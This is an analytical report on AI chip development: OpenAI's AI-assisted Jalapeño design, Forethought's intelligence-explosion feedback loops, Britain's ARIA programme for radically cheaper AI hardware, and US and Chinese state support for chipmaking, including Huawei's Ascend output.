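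Futurum Group suggests watching whether the second Jalapeño takes even less time. I doubt that would settle much either way, because a second design can reuse much of the first. A company could learn more by having two similar teams design the same part of a chip, only one of them with AI tools, and comparing the time they took and the quality of their circuits.

### What the models did

Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, has described engineers setting hundreds of AI agents to work overnight. The agents check that circuits behave as specified, make sure signals arrive within a clock cycle, and try to shrink the circuits. They read the logs, work out what went wrong, change the settings and run the design software again, while people still decide what to build.

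The evidence is better for single circuits, since engineers can compare the AI's version with the one it replaced. OpenAI published a report on this work in November, and a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑* (2026), gives the main figures. OpenAI began in early 2025 with GPT-4o, now a very old model. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. An adder shrank by a similar amount at the same speed. OpenAI estimates that the changes cut logic area by about 13% in the chip's vector units and about 10% in its matrix units, and says that tests on the finished silicon confirmed the improvements. In August, its estimate for the vector units was 8%, according to Shan and colleagues.

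These savings apply to parts of the chip. If the matrix units filled 30% of the processor and the vector units 10%, the processor as a whole would shrink by

0.30 × 10% + 0.10 × 13% = 4.3%

OpenAI could fill that space with more arithmetic units, but they would do little for a user waiting on memory.

AI may have helped more with the chip's software. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's models wrote programs that ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as human experts' versions. If those parts made up half of the running time, the whole model would run about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. Within two months, the team also got three open-weight models running well with the AI's help, although none had been part of the original plan. Such help could lower the software barrier that protects Nvidia.

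### AMD and the design-software companies

OpenAI has since applied the same method to AMD's chips. The headline of Ferreira (2026), *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, overstates the gain in PPA, a combined measure of power, performance and area. According to 凤凰网, 14% was the best result among the GPU's important blocks, not an average for the whole chip. For AMD's next flagship CPU, the gains in key blocks were below 10%.

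The AMD work is still stronger evidence than Jalapeño in one respect, because AMD's engineers had already optimised these blocks heavily, whereas OpenAI's first chip probably had easier savings to find. AMD has put some of the changes into a design it recently sent to the factory. OpenAI says the models made about a year's normal progress in under five months, but that too rests on an estimate of what people would have done without them.

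Chip designers used AI before language models could do this work. Synopsys and Cadence, which sell most of the industry's design software, offer tools that try huge numbers of settings and learn which ones give good layouts. With Synopsys's tool, Samsung got 12% more performance, 25% less power and 5% less area on its 2-nanometre process. Customers and vendors tend to publicise their successes, so the typical gain may be smaller.

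The next step is for a language model to operate the design software itself. OpenAI and Synopsys are building a model to do this, according to *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026). OpenAI has also tested its models on designing a processor core from a written specification, a task much closer to designing a whole chip than shrinking a multiplier is.

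### Three ways that AI could speed up its own progress

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops that could cause one. AI could improve AI software, design better chips, or build more chips with the help of robots.

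Forethought measures progress in "effective compute", which counts better methods as if they were extra hardware. A method that needs half as much computation for the same result doubles effective compute.

| Loop | Work that AI would take over | Main delay | Possible increase in effective compute | Chance that this loop alone makes progress accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI developers | About 3 months to train a new model | 10^12-fold | About 50% |
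| Chip technology | Research and design at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and make chips | 10^6-fold | About 65% |
| Chip production | All labour in building and running chip factories | Years to build factories | 10^5-fold | About 80% |

Forethought calls these numbers very rough. For software, it assumes that the first AI to match top human experts will need 10^29 FLOP of training, while a person learns with the equivalent of about 10^24. Closing that gap would give a factor of 10^5, and Forethought guesses that methods could improve by another factor of 10^7 beyond the human brain. For chips, it expects about a hundredfold improvement from the present kind of technology. The rest of the estimated chip improvement would require getting close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. The energy available on Earth limits production,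 and capturing all of the sun's output would raise that limit by a factor of 10^9.

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first because it is entirely virtual and AI companies can collect data on their own staff doing it. Chip research depends more on experiments and on knowledge that specialists pass on in person. Forethought expects factory work to come last because it needs capable robots.

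A loop can speed things up once and then fade. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort has to more than double the result. Let r be the number of times the result doubles when total research doubles. Suppose AI has done one unit of research so far and now does one unit a year, and that its speed rises in line with the result. One more year doubles the total to two units. The speed is then 2^r units a year, and the next doubling needs two more units, so it takes

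2 / 2^r years

With r = 1.2, that is 0.87 years, and each later doubling is quicker again. With r = 0.8 it is 1.15 years, and progress slows down. At r = 1 every doubling takes exactly a year. (The sum treats speed as constant between doublings, which affects the number of years but not the dividing line at 1.)

Forethought's central estimate for software is r = 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so r could be above or below 1. For hardware, past data suggests that doubling all research inputs produced about five doublings of computation per dollar. That would put r far above 1, but the inputs included laboratories and test equipment as well as people's thinking, and AI supplies only the thinking. Progress may also get harder near the physical limits. Forethought still expects r for hardware to stay above 1.

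### Where Jalapeño fits

Jalapeño belongs mainly to the part of the chip technology loop with the shortest delay. A factory can often start printing a new design straight away, whereas a better machine from ASML has to be built and installed first. The programs that AI wrote for the chip belong to the software loop. They get more work out of the same silicon, and OpenAI can improve them at any time.

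The chip only does inference, and OpenAI still relies on Nvidia for training. But the chip could speed up research, much of which uses inference.

The gains from AI-designed circuits are small compared with the millionfold improvement in chips that Forethought estimates is possible. Ten successive 10% cuts in area would fit only 2.9 times as many circuits on the same silicon. Most of the improvement would have to come from new transistors, memory and manufacturing methods, and OpenAI relied on suppliers for its transistors, memory and manufacturing in Jalapeño. The models also did only part of the design work, while Forethought's estimates of acceleration assume that AI has taken over all of it.

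Another loop, a financial one, is already at work. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), writes that cheaper inference brings in more customers, whose payments fund better models and chips. Friar expects lower costs to increase total use of AI. This loop doesn't need AI to do any research, but it gives companies money to buy more chips and pay for new factories.

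### What still takes time

OpenAI sent the Jalapeño design to the factory in November 2025. According to Shan and colleagues, its engineers had had working chips for only about three months by August 2026. The first samples therefore took roughly six months to arrive. In August, a revised version with about 25% better performance per watt was in production at TSMC. OpenAI was still testing whether the chip was ready for mass production and planned to collect reliability data from data centres until January 2027.

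Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that only a limited number of systems would be in place by the end of 2026. Shan and colleagues expect most of the planned output at the end of 2027, about two years after tape-out. Including the nine months of design, the project would take about 33 months to reach large volumes. Even if AI had finished the design in a day, the project would have been only about a quarter shorter.

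The first large target is 100 megawatts. A rack of 128 chips and its companion rack of ordinary processors need about 160 kilowatts, so that is enough for

100,000 / 160 × 128 = 80,000 chips

before allowing for cooling. At an assumed design cost of $1 billion, each of those chips would carry $12,500 of it, and at a gigawatt the share would fall to $1,250. OpenAI therefore needs volume, and for that it depends on TSMC's packaging lines and on memory makers. Tom's Hardware pointed out before the chip's announcement that Nvidia and AMD had taken much of the near-term packaging capacity, that SK Hynix and Samsung were putting existing customers first, and that neither Broadcom nor OpenAI could control this. A smaller multiplier doesn't shorten the queue for memory.

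Companies can reduce the effect of these delays by overlapping their projects. OpenAI was well into designing its second generation of chips before the first had entered service. Long manufacturing times don't stop it from starting new designs every year, but they do mean a long delay before AI models can run on the chips that earlier models helped to design.

### Can the slow steps hold back the rest?

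Forethought's argument looks most vulnerable here. If better AI needs better chips, and better chips need new machines and factories, then speeding up design might just move the delay to building those machines and factories. Jalapeño's schedule fits this concern well, as does Fuchs and Wentzlaff's finding that specialised chips come to depend on better transistors.

Forethought answers that AI will automate the fastest steps first. Those steps will produce more capable AI, which can find ways to shorten the slow ones, such as faster methods of building factories. It adds that the slowest steps often contribute little to progress. Basic materials science can take a very long time to affect chips, but Forethought thinks chip design and ASML's research matter more.

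The second part of that answer is weaker than the first because ASML's research, one of the two main sources of progress that Forethought names, is itself slow to reach the factory. The first part depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. If physical equipment stays fixed and thinking accounts for a constant share of hardware progress, doubling the thinking alone gives five doublings multiplied by that share. Progress would accelerate if the share were above 20%, which seems plausible. But thinking can't replace some experiments. If engineers must print a test wafer to learn whether each idea works, and the number of test wafers doesn't grow, extra ideas soon stop helping.

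The answer also affects who would control an intelligence explosion. A software-driven explosion could run on existing chips (part of what researchers call a hardware overhang), and Forethought thinks it might leave a single country or company far ahead. One that needed new chip technology would give Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands a say, because their companies make the chips, the memory and the chipmaking machines. OpenAI has reduced its dependence on Nvidia by designing Jalapeño, but it needs those companies as much as before.

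## Britain's programme to cut the cost of AI hardware a thousandfold

The Scaling Compute programme, run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), aims to make AI hardware more than 1,000 times cheaper. OpenAI, Google and Cerebras all build digital chips, which do exact arithmetic on ones and zeros. ARIA is paying researchers to try circuits that compute with electric currents, random noise or light instead.

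Parliament established ARIA in January 2023 to fund research with a high chance of failure but very large benefits if it works, and the government's science department sponsors it, according to the University of Oxford's *New, ARIA-backed project aims to unlock radically cheaper AI hardware* (2024). ARIA is modelled on DARPA, the American defence agency that DatacenterDynamics credits with a key role in creating the internet and GPS. ARIA hires programme directors for fixed terms and lets them choose the projects. Suraj Bramhavar, an electrical engineer, has run Scaling Compute from the start and is nearing the end of his term.

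### The argument for a thousandfold cut

For about 60 years, computing kept getting cheaper because chipmakers fitted more transistors onto each chip at a lower cost per transistor. Bramhavar argues in *Unlocking AI compute hardware at 1/1000th the cost* (2023) that this trend has ended just as AI has increased demand for computing. ARIA put the cost of training the largest models at over £100 million in 2024. The world's biggest companies already work hard on chip layouts and algorithms, so Bramhavar looked for savings in the underlying physical operations.

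His evidence that large savings are possible is that brains process information with far less energy than computers do. Brains don't separate memory from processing, they work with noisy signals, and they have no central clock. Neural networks also tolerate small errors, so they may not need the precision that digital chips use energy to achieve. This evidence shows that efficient computing is physically possible, but not that any particular circuit will achieve it.

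The claim that progress has ended is too strong. Epoch AI's estimates still have AI hardware improving by 35% to 49% a year in computation per dollar, though some of that came from shorter numbers. At those rates, a thousandfold gain would take

ln 1,000 / ln 1.49 ≈ 17 years

ln 1,000 / ln 1.35 ≈ 23 years

ARIA gave its teams at most four. It also wants them to avoid relying mainly on the most advanced factories. If they succeed, buyers could get AI chips without waiting for production capacity at TSMC.

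### From £42 million to nearly £100 million

ARIA's call for proposals, *Scaling compute* (2024), budgeted £42 million in March. Up to £26 million was for working hardware, £8 million for more radical ideas, £5 million for simulation software and £3 million for independent testing. By the autumn the budget had grown to nearly £50 million, and ARIA's *A deep dive on Scaling Compute* (2024) introduced 12 teams. Two write simulators, two work on networks and eight are developing new ways to compute.

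In February 2026 ARIA committed another £50 million to a test site, the Scaling Inference Lab. CommonAI (2026), which runs the lab, announced a first grant of £16 million from that sum. On its *Scaling Compute* page, ARIA now puts the whole programme at nearly £100 million. In June the UK government promised at least £20 million more for the lab in *A decisive shift to power British AI*.

The research money averages about £4 million per team. That can pay for a prototype, but it is under 1% of the $1 billion assumed earlier for designing a leading AI chip. American and Chinese state programmes are far larger than Britain's.

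### Multiplying inside the memory

A conventional chip fetches each parameter from memory, multiplies an input by it and adds up the results. An array of resistors can do all of this in one place. Each resistor stores one parameter as its conductance, which measures how easily current flows through it. The inputs are voltages across the resistors. The current through a resistor equals its voltage times its conductance (Ohm's law), so each current represents an input multiplied by a parameter. Currents that meet on a wire add up (Kirchhoff's law), so the total current represents the sum of those products.

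The small example from the TPU works here too. The first row of resistors has conductances 1 and 2, and the second row has 3 and 4. Engineers apply 5 volts to the first row and 6 volts to the second. The two output wires then carry

5 × 1 + 6 × 3 = 23

5 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 34

The circuit produces both answers almost simultaneously, without moving any parameters. Bramhavar cites projections that this kind of hardware could be more than a thousand times as efficient, but cautions that its precision is limited. If every resistor could be 5% off, the answer of 23 might come out anywhere between 21.9 and 24.2. The circuit also has to convert its inputs to voltages and its output currents back to digital numbers, which takes time and energy.

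The success of 4-bit formats suggests that inference can work at low precision, but training needs more. A Cornell team in the programme is designing training methods that could work on imprecise analogue hardware.

Fractile, a London start-up, joined the programme to build analogue multiplication arrays. The Next Web (2026) described in May a Fractile design that did multiplication inside SRAM, the fast on-chip memory that Cerebras uses. Fractile claimed it could run frontier models up to 100 times as fast as GPUs at a tenth of the cost, though the speed figure in newer material for investors was 25 times. The company had disclosed only simulations and results from small pieces of silicon.

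By November the design had changed. *London’s Fractile raises $720M for memory-first AI chips and hits $7B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Fractile now stacks custom DRAM, a denser kind of memory, with the processing circuits, which makes room for large models that wouldn't fit in SRAM. Data still travels between memory and processor, but only over a very short distance. Fractile's founder, Walter Goodwin, now claims inference up to 10 times as fast, down from 100. The two figures may refer to different designs and comparisons, so the drop doesn't prove that the technology got worse. Fractile has no production chip and plans its first for 2027.

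### Inverting a matrix with noise

Normal Computing, an American start-up with a London team, computes with the random fluctuations that digital chips suppress. Its ARIA project is about inverting matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying by a matrix's inverse undoes multiplying by the matrix, just as multiplying by 1/4 undoes multiplying by 4. On a digital computer, the time needed to invert a matrix grows roughly with the cube of its size, so a matrix with twice as many rows and columns takes about eight times as long.

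Standard training methods don't need to invert large matrices. Some alternatives do, and the computation this takes is one reason they haven't clearly outperformed the standard methods. ARIA hopes that hardware that inverts matrices efficiently would lead researchers to reconsider these alternatives, so the hardware might be useful only if someone also finds a better training method.

The simplest example of the physics is a single capacitor, a part that stores electric charge. Random noise makes its voltage jitter around zero. A bigger capacitor needs more energy to reach a given voltage, so its voltage jitters less. In suitable units, the average squared voltage is 1/C, where C is the capacitance. Engineers can therefore find the inverse of 4 by setting C to 4 and measuring the average squared voltage, which is 1/4.

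With two capacitors of size 1, joined by a third of size 1, the stored energy is

½V₁² + ½V₂² + ½(V₁ − V₂)² = ½(2V₁² − 2V₁V₂ + 2V₂²)

The coefficients on the right form the matrix A, with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). High-energy states are exponentially less likely than low-energy ones. The joining capacitor stores energy whenever the two voltages differ, so the voltages tend to rise and fall together. Over many readings, the square of each voltage averages 2/3, and the product of the two voltages averages 1/3. These averages form the matrix with rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), which is the inverse of A. The circuit settles into this pattern by itself, so the user only has to take readings and average their squares and products.

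Melanson, Abu Khater and colleagues (2023), in *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications*, built a circuit board with eight such cells and 28 couplings, one for each pair. They used it to invert 4-by-4 and 8-by-8 matrices, and three copies of the board gave similar results. The error fell as they took more readings, then levelled off above zero, probably because the capacitors didn't exactly match their labelled values.

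Averaging noise is also a slow way to get precision. With n independent readings, the typical error in the average of their squares is about √(2/n), so reaching the 1% accuracy that ARIA asks for takes roughly 20,000 readings. Halving the error takes four times as many readings. Melanson and colleagues used 12,000, which takes a millisecond at the board's top rate of 12 million a second, while an ordinary processor can invert an 8-by-8 matrix in about a microsecond.

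The noise came from a digital chip on the board rather than from heat, so the team could control its strength. The experiment confirmed the mathematics but couldn't measure how much energy natural noise would save.

Any advantage would come at larger sizes. Melanson and colleagues modelled a bigger machine on a related task, drawing random numbers with a chosen pattern of correlations. They estimated that it would overtake an Nvidia A6000 GPU at about 3,000 cells, and that with 10,000 cells it would be about ten times as fast and use a tenth of the energy. ARIA's target for inversion is a tenth of the time and a thousandth of the energy. The model also assumes that every cell connects to every other, which means

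3,000 × 2,999 / 2 ≈ 4.5 million couplings

and that engineers can set each component with 16-bit precision. The capacitor in each cell of the real board had four settings.

Normal Computing has since moved from circuit boards to silicon. It sent its first chip, CN101, to the factory in June 2025 and ran it successfully that August. *NORMAL ASICs* lists the chip's dimension as 256 and describes a successor of 1,000 or more that the company plans for 2026. The company advertises up to 1,000 times better energy efficiency on selected tasks, but it had not yet benchmarked CN101 when it announced the chip. ARIA's *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) reports that CN101 produced data in its first test, but gives no speed or energy measurements. ARIA says it is still unclear whether the useful signal will survive in larger systems.

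### Faster paths between chips

New circuits will still have to exchange data. Alphawave Semi, a chip company in the programme, is working on optical connections that carry more than 10 terabits a second per millimetre of chip edge. A large chip, 28 millimetres on a side, has 112 millimetres of edge. If a tenth of that edge held these connections, the chip could exchange about 14 terabytes a second, several times the link bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin. An Oxford team led by Noa Zilberman is studying the design of whole networks, including how to keep them running when parts fail.

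Oriole Networks, a partner of the Scaling Inference Lab, wants to remove electronic switches from the middle of the network. In most data centres, an electronic switch converts light from a fibre into electrical signals, reads the address, holds the data until the outgoing link is free, and converts the data back into light. An optical circuit switch instead sets up a path in advance, and the light passes straight through.

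The difficulty is that changing the path can take much longer than sending the data. Sending 100 kilobytes at 100 gigabytes a second takes one microsecond. A switch that needs 10 milliseconds to move its mirrors would take 10,000 times as long as that, while one that changes in 10 nanoseconds would add only 1% to the sending time. Oriole's switches change paths in nanoseconds.

According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *How Oriole & AMD Built a $68M AI Inference Testbed*, the system cuts power use in the network core by 81% and GPU idle time from 60% to under 1%. The lab has yet to test these claims on its own rack, and idle time varies widely with the workload. Even if the claims hold, each GPU's working time would rise only about 2.5 times, from 40% to 99%.

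### Why a thousandfold gain can vanish

Suppose that arithmetic takes 30% of a system's running time, and moving data takes the other 70%. A new circuit makes the arithmetic 1,000 times faster. The job now takes 70% of the old time plus 0.03%, so the whole system speeds up by

1 / (0.70 + 0.30/1,000) ≈ 1.43 times

Engineers call this rule Amdahl's law. If the work that takes up a fraction f of the running time becomes s times faster, the total speed-up is 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

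| Share of time that becomes 1,000 times faster | Speed-up of the whole system |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 9.9 times |
| 99% | 91 times |
| 99.9% | 500 times |

The real result can be worse than the formula gives, because chips often do arithmetic while they wait for data. If the data always arrives after the arithmetic is finished, faster arithmetic saves no time.

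By the end of 2025, memory made up two-thirds of the component cost of an AI chip, so even a free processor would cut that cost by only a third. Making arithmetic, memory and networking each ten times faster would make the whole job ten times faster, not a thousand times. Gains multiply only when they apply to the same part of the job, for example when a new algorithm needs a tenth of the operations and a new circuit does each of them at a tenth of the cost.

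An improvement to one part can also become more valuable when other parts get better. In the example, halving the time spent moving data makes the original system about 1.5 times as fast. Once arithmetic takes almost no time, the same change doubles the speed.

ARIA funded simulators so that teams could estimate these effects before paying to make a chip. The Scaling Inference Lab will test them in real machines. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026) describes a plan to build an experimental rack every six months, each with one unproven technology, and compare the racks with commercial systems on real workloads. The first rack tests older and cheaper GPUs, each handling a few layers of a model. The second combines different kinds of chip and gives each the work it does best, and the third tests Oriole's switches. ARIA has since added a fourth with Lumai, a company whose hardware computes with light.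 ARIA turned down proposals for optical computing in 2024, though it called the field promising.

### A target that keeps moving

The 2024 call measured cost with an industry benchmark in which 512 H100s trained a version of GPT-3 in 58 minutes. ARIA put the cost of hardware and operation at £4.4 million, so the goal was to do the same job for about £4,400. The baseline is low, at £8,600 per GPU, about a third of the H100 price that Epoch AI gives. ARIA acknowledged that it had left out switches, cables and cooling.

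Ordinary chips also improve while the teams work. If performance per dollar grows 35% to 49% a year, hardware gets 3.3 to 4.9 times cheaper over four years. A prototype ten times cheaper than a 2024 GPU would then be only two or three times cheaper than a 2028 GPU, not counting the cost of turning it into a product.

The hardware's workload changed as well. *Moving Targets in AI* (Bramhavar, 2025) points to OpenAI's reasoning models, which improve their answers by generating long chains of thought, and to DeepSeek's more efficient training methods. The original target covered only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. Bramhavar asked the teams whether to switch to a technical goal such as operations per watt. Most wanted to keep the cost target, because technical specifications miss too much of what decides whether anyone adopts a chip. ARIA then offered up to £2 million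 for a benchmarking team to track commercial hardware and publish its findings quarterly until autumn 2027.

By September 2026 ARIA was describing its original target as a thousandfold cut in the cost of "running large-scale AI", although the target in the 2024 call was for the cost of training. Bramhavar had chosen training because most hardware researchers and investors were already working on inference.

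The change makes sense because reasoning models and AI agents use far more inference than earlier systems did. According to IT Brief UK, developers often name inference as a major source of long-term cost and energy use. Inference is also the easier market for a start-up to enter. Normal Computing designed CN101 for inference with diffusion models, which produce an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps.

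But public money is needed least for inference. Fractile's latest funding round alone was more than five times the size of ARIA's whole programme. The main argument for the lab is its value for testing. Start-ups often have to develop parts in isolation, because they can't try them in a large AI system unless a big cloud company gives them access. A public test site could help them and give investors evidence of which claims fail.

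### What happens if it works

ARIA says cheaper compute would widen access, support economic growth and reduce dependence on a few factories. Its thesis, call for proposals and programme updates don't discuss how people might misuse much cheaper hardware, or whether it could make AI systems harder to control. If the programme met its target, a training run that needs £100 million of hardware today would need £100,000, which would weaken any regulation that relies on compute being expensive.

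The call required applicants to identify "major ethical, legal or regulatory risks" and plan how to reduce them, and ARIA checks applicants for national security risks. Both steps apply to one project at a time. A team designing a better optical link can reasonably answer that its own work is harmless, but the larger risk comes from many such advances together.

The danger seems remote at present, since none of ARIA's teams has published even a tenfold saving in a complete AI system. But ARIA justifies the programme by how much would change if an unlikely idea worked, and the same reasoning applies to the harm that idea could do. ARIA is also well placed to give early warning, because its benchmarking work already tracks the cost of AI computation and its lab will measure how much new hardware lowers it.

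## American and Chinese state support for AI chips

The United States and China spend far more on chips than Britain does, but they put most of the money into factories rather than new kinds of processor. Both also restrict trade. American export controls prohibit sales of the best AI chips to China, and China has limited imports of some chips that the United States was willing to sell.

### American money for factories

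The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for companies that build or expand chip factories in the United States, or make materials and equipment for them, and $11 billion for research. According to GAO's audit for Congress, *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), the Department of Commerce had awarded about $31.7 billion to 24 companies for 49 projects by July 2026. It had paid out only $13.1 billion by April, because most companies have to reach a milestone, such as installing equipment, before they get the next payment.

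The Act also created a tax credit for chip factories, originally 25% of the investment. Congress raised it to 35% in 2025, for projects that start construction by the end of 2026. The credit has no ceiling, so a company that spends $20 billion on a factory gets $7 billion back, nearly as much as Intel's grant. Companies that only design chips don't qualify.

The Commerce Department cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion for research, including the award for a National Semiconductor Technology Center, which the law requires. GAO found that the department had no detailed plan for meeting its legal duties without those awards.

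Some of this money is now going to AI hardware. In July 2026 the Department of Commerce (2026) signed letters of intent with seven companies for up to $874 million, though none of the awards is final. GlobalFoundries would get the largest share, $300 million, to put optical links beside AI processors. Kepler would get $245 million for a new kind of AI memory, and Multibeam $140 million for packaging. Only one of the seven, Extropic, is developing a new kind of processor, which computes with noise, as Normal Computing's does. It would get up to $75 million.

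Private spending is far larger. The world's capital spending on AI is nearly $1 trillion a year, so about five days of it equals the $13.1 billion that Commerce had paid out in almost four years. The comparison is loose because much of the private money buys data centres and finished chips, but manufacturers also decide to build factories because of those purchases. The gap is just as wide for new chip designs. Venture investors put $8.3 billion into AI chip start-ups in the first months of 2026, and Extropic's $75 million is less than Nvidia's operating expenses for one day.

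### The government as a shareholder

In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel. Stan (2026), in *'Rejection will have consequences'*, reports that Intel gave up the shares in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants it had already won, and that court documents show the Commerce Department did not treat the deal as a negotiation. A judge will hear a shareholder case over the deal on 10 December 2026.

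The US government received 433.3 million Intel shares at about $20.50 each. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) reports that they were worth about $61 billion at their peak in June 2026 and $24 billion in early November. That leaves taxpayers about $15 billion ahead, on paper, on money the government had planned to give away.

In return for its Intel shares, the government loosened the conditions on Intel's funding. GAO reports that Commerce dropped all the milestones Intel had not yet reached. Intel's six projects now count as complete once the company has spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs, even if it has no working factory. Under the original terms, Intel had to build to get paid. As a shareholder, the government gains if Intel's share price rises, and a company can raise its share price by cancelling a factory that looks unprofitable.

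Commerce has since regularly required shares in return for its support. NIST (2026), the agency that runs the programme, reports that Commerce will take a minority stake in each of the seven companies from July and that it took one in SandboxAQ, which uses AI to look for new materials. USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company, gave shares worth $277 million for a $277 million grant, which makes the grant closer to an investment than a subsidy.

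### How much of this was about AI

Very little of the American funding for chip factories was a response to demand for AI compute. Congress authorised the programme at the start of 2021, during a chip shortage that had exposed the risk of depending on a few foreign suppliers, and funded it months before ChatGPT came out. The Government Accountability Office found that the Commerce Department gave most weight to economic and national security when choosing projects. The earlier awards went to factories making many types of chip, from the most advanced to quite old designs.

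The newest awards have even less to do with AI. The Commerce Department granted $765 million for nine projects between August 2025 and July 2026. Three companies that process minerals or make magnets received 70% of that, and most of the rest went to Bosch for chips that control electric power.

Some of the factories will still help AI, because advanced factories in Arizona or Ohio can make AI processors as well as phone chips. If Intel's factories become good enough, AI chip designers will have an alternative to TSMC. But AI companies' orders would probably have paid for more advanced factories somewhere in the world without the Act, so the subsidies mainly affect where companies build them.

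### China's funds and Huawei's chips

China started earlier than the United States. Its main state fund for chips, the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the "Big Fund"), has bought shares in chip companies since 2014. It raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, a total of nearly $100 billion. The fund invests this money over many years, and local governments add more. Most of the fund's money, like the American grants, has gone to manufacturing. It has backed companies including SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and the memory maker CXMT.

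The telecoms company Huawei designs China's best-known AI chips, the Ascend series, and depends on both of those manufacturers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of the AI chips made in 2025.

SMIC can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. It uses older machines, whose light has a longer wavelength and can't print the finest lines in a single pass. SMIC therefore splits a pattern into several coarser ones and prints them one after another on the same layer. Each extra pass takes time and has to line up almost perfectly with the last. SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre this way, according to Epoch AI's study of Huawei, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin fits 224 million.

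The difficult process also leaves more faults, which limits the size of the chips. In one of Epoch AI's examples, 70% of phone chips with an area of 137 square millimetres work. If faults land at random, the same fault rate gives

0.70^(665/137) ≈ 18%

for a piece of silicon the size of those in Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, and 35% for one of 400 square millimetres. Huawei got many of the larger pieces from TSMC. For this year's chip, the Ascend 950, it relies much more on SMIC, and it has cut the size of each piece to about 400 square millimetres.

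Huawei's Ascend 950 is a weak chip by current standards. It does about 1 petaFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, half as much as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. With 4-bit numbers it reaches 2 petaFLOP/s, compared with 13.5 for Nvidia's B300. The gap is smaller per dollar. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the better version of the 950 and $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but no more memory bandwidth per dollar.

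### Memory sets the limit

In 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would soon be able to make enough processors for Huawei. High-bandwidth memory is scarcer. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of it abroad before American controls took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. CXMT is only beginning to make high-bandwidth memory.

Huawei designed two versions of its 950 chip to cope with the shortage of fast memory. The 950PR uses slower, more plentiful memory and processes users' prompts, where bandwidth matters least. The 950DT uses the fast memory and generates answers. The table below gives Epoch AI's estimates of this year's output. In the last column, a 950 counts as half an H100 and a 910C as 0.8 of one.

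| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory | 430,000 | 345,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

About 44% of that computing power depends on foreign memory that Huawei can no longer buy legally. The mix is uncertain, and the smuggled amounts are little more than guesses, but the total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans. Nvidia should ship 5.9 million chips this year, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

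Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that at its annual conference in September, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but admitted that it can't make enough chips to meet demand. The 960 should go on sale in 2027.

Epoch AI doesn't expect Huawei to catch up with Nvidia this decade. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Even on very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12% to 18% of what Nvidia makes in 2028.

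Huawei's longer-term answer is to stack layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Two layers can hold up to twice as many transistors in the same area without finer printing. Huawei reports that its first partly folded phone chip fits 54% more transistors in the same area. AI chips will be harder to stack because they are bigger and run much hotter. The first folded Ascend chip is due in 2030, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack denser circuits in 2028.

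### Linking many weak chips

Until then, Huawei's main way to compete is to connect more chips. According to Huawei, its chairman at the time, Eric Xu, said in 2025 that the company would rely on the manufacturing processes available in mainland China and meet demand by building what it calls SuperPoDs. A SuperPoD is a group of machines with links fast enough for them to work as one.

An earlier system, the CloudMatrix 384, shows what this gains. It joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks. At 16 bits each chip does about 0.8 petaFLOP/s, and each GPU in Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack does about 2.5, so the two systems reach

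384 × 0.8 ≈ 307 petaFLOP/s

72 × 2.5 = 180 petaFLOP/s

Huawei's system is rated at 1.7 times the speed of Nvidia's rack, but it uses more than five times as many chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's system draws about 560 kilowatts and Nvidia's 145, so Huawei's needs about 2.3 times as much power to do the same amount of computation.

Huawei's 384-chip system uses about 560 kilowatts to deliver 307 petaFLOP/s, while Nvidia's hardware would need about 250 kilowatts. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the extra 310 kilowatts cost about $220,000 a year, which is small compared with the $7.7 million cost of the chips at $20,000 each. The greater difficulty is finding enough electricity, because a company that could run its models on a 1-gigawatt site full of Nvidia's chips would need 2.3 gigawatts for Huawei's. China builds power stations quickly, so this matters less there than in the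 United States.

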